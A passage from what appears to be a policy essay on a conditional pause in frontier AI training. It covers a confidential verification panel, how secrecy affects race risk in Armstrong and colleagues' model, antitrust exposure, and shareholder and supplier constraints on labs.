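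Dewar and colleagues take misrepresentation seriously and prefer signposts that are hard to fake. The panel can choose its own testing dates, count only abilities that a model demonstrates, and treat licensing frontier methods as a breach. The lab's employees could report to the panel in confidence. A determined company could still hide a model, but it would need many employees to stay silent.

Secrecy is a harder problem because it can also reduce risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, races are usually more dangerous when teams know more about each other. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and skill mattering ten times as much as cutting corners, the risk is 1.3 percent if each team knows only its own capability and about 10 percent if both know everything. If a team knows how close its rival is, it knows how much safety it has to give up to win. Saunders's advice to keep checking on rivals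 can therefore add to the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for labs to trust each other, which they must do if they are ever to slow down together.

The panel can reduce this problem by collecting each company's figures in confidence and reporting only whether the lab has reached a threshold. Some information would still get out, because if the lab suddenly stopped training at the upper limit, everyone would know that it was a year ahead. In the model, though, a leader with a long lead can still act safely when everybody knows about the lead. News that the lower limit applied would be more worrying, since several companies would learn that the race was nearly level. The panel could delay announcing it for a few months, as long as the lab acted on the finding immediately.

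American antitrust law is mainly about agreements between competitors, so a condition that one lab adopts and applies by itself is much safer than a pact. But a public offer to stop if rivals stop could look like an invitation to collude, and companies can get into trouble for exchanging confidential figures about future products. The three conditions avoid most of these risks because they depend on facts about rivals rather than promises from them, and because the figures go to the panel and not to the lab. If several labs used the same panel and the same thresholds, regulators might suspect that the panel was coordinating them. A lab can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge the plan.

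Investors could object that they paid for growth. The directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns, so Anthropic and OpenAI have more room to adopt such a condition than Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company. But shareholders can still vote for new directors. Someone who bought shares after reading the condition would have little reason to complain when it took effect, but Anthropic has already sold shares to the public, so it would be changing the terms for existing owners. Its share price rose when it announced a six-week delay, which suggests that shareholders might tolerate a short pause but is weak evidence about a permanent one.

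A lab's suppliers may be a bigger obstacle than its shareholders. Calvin put Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, and a company that owes that much for years ahead can't easily stop training the models whose revenue covers the bill. RAND's hedging actions would help most here. Before signing, a lab could negotiate the right to resell its computing power or cancel part of the order if an expiry condition takes effect. Suppliers would charge for that right, and the price would be a fair measure of how much the lab's promise to stop is worth.
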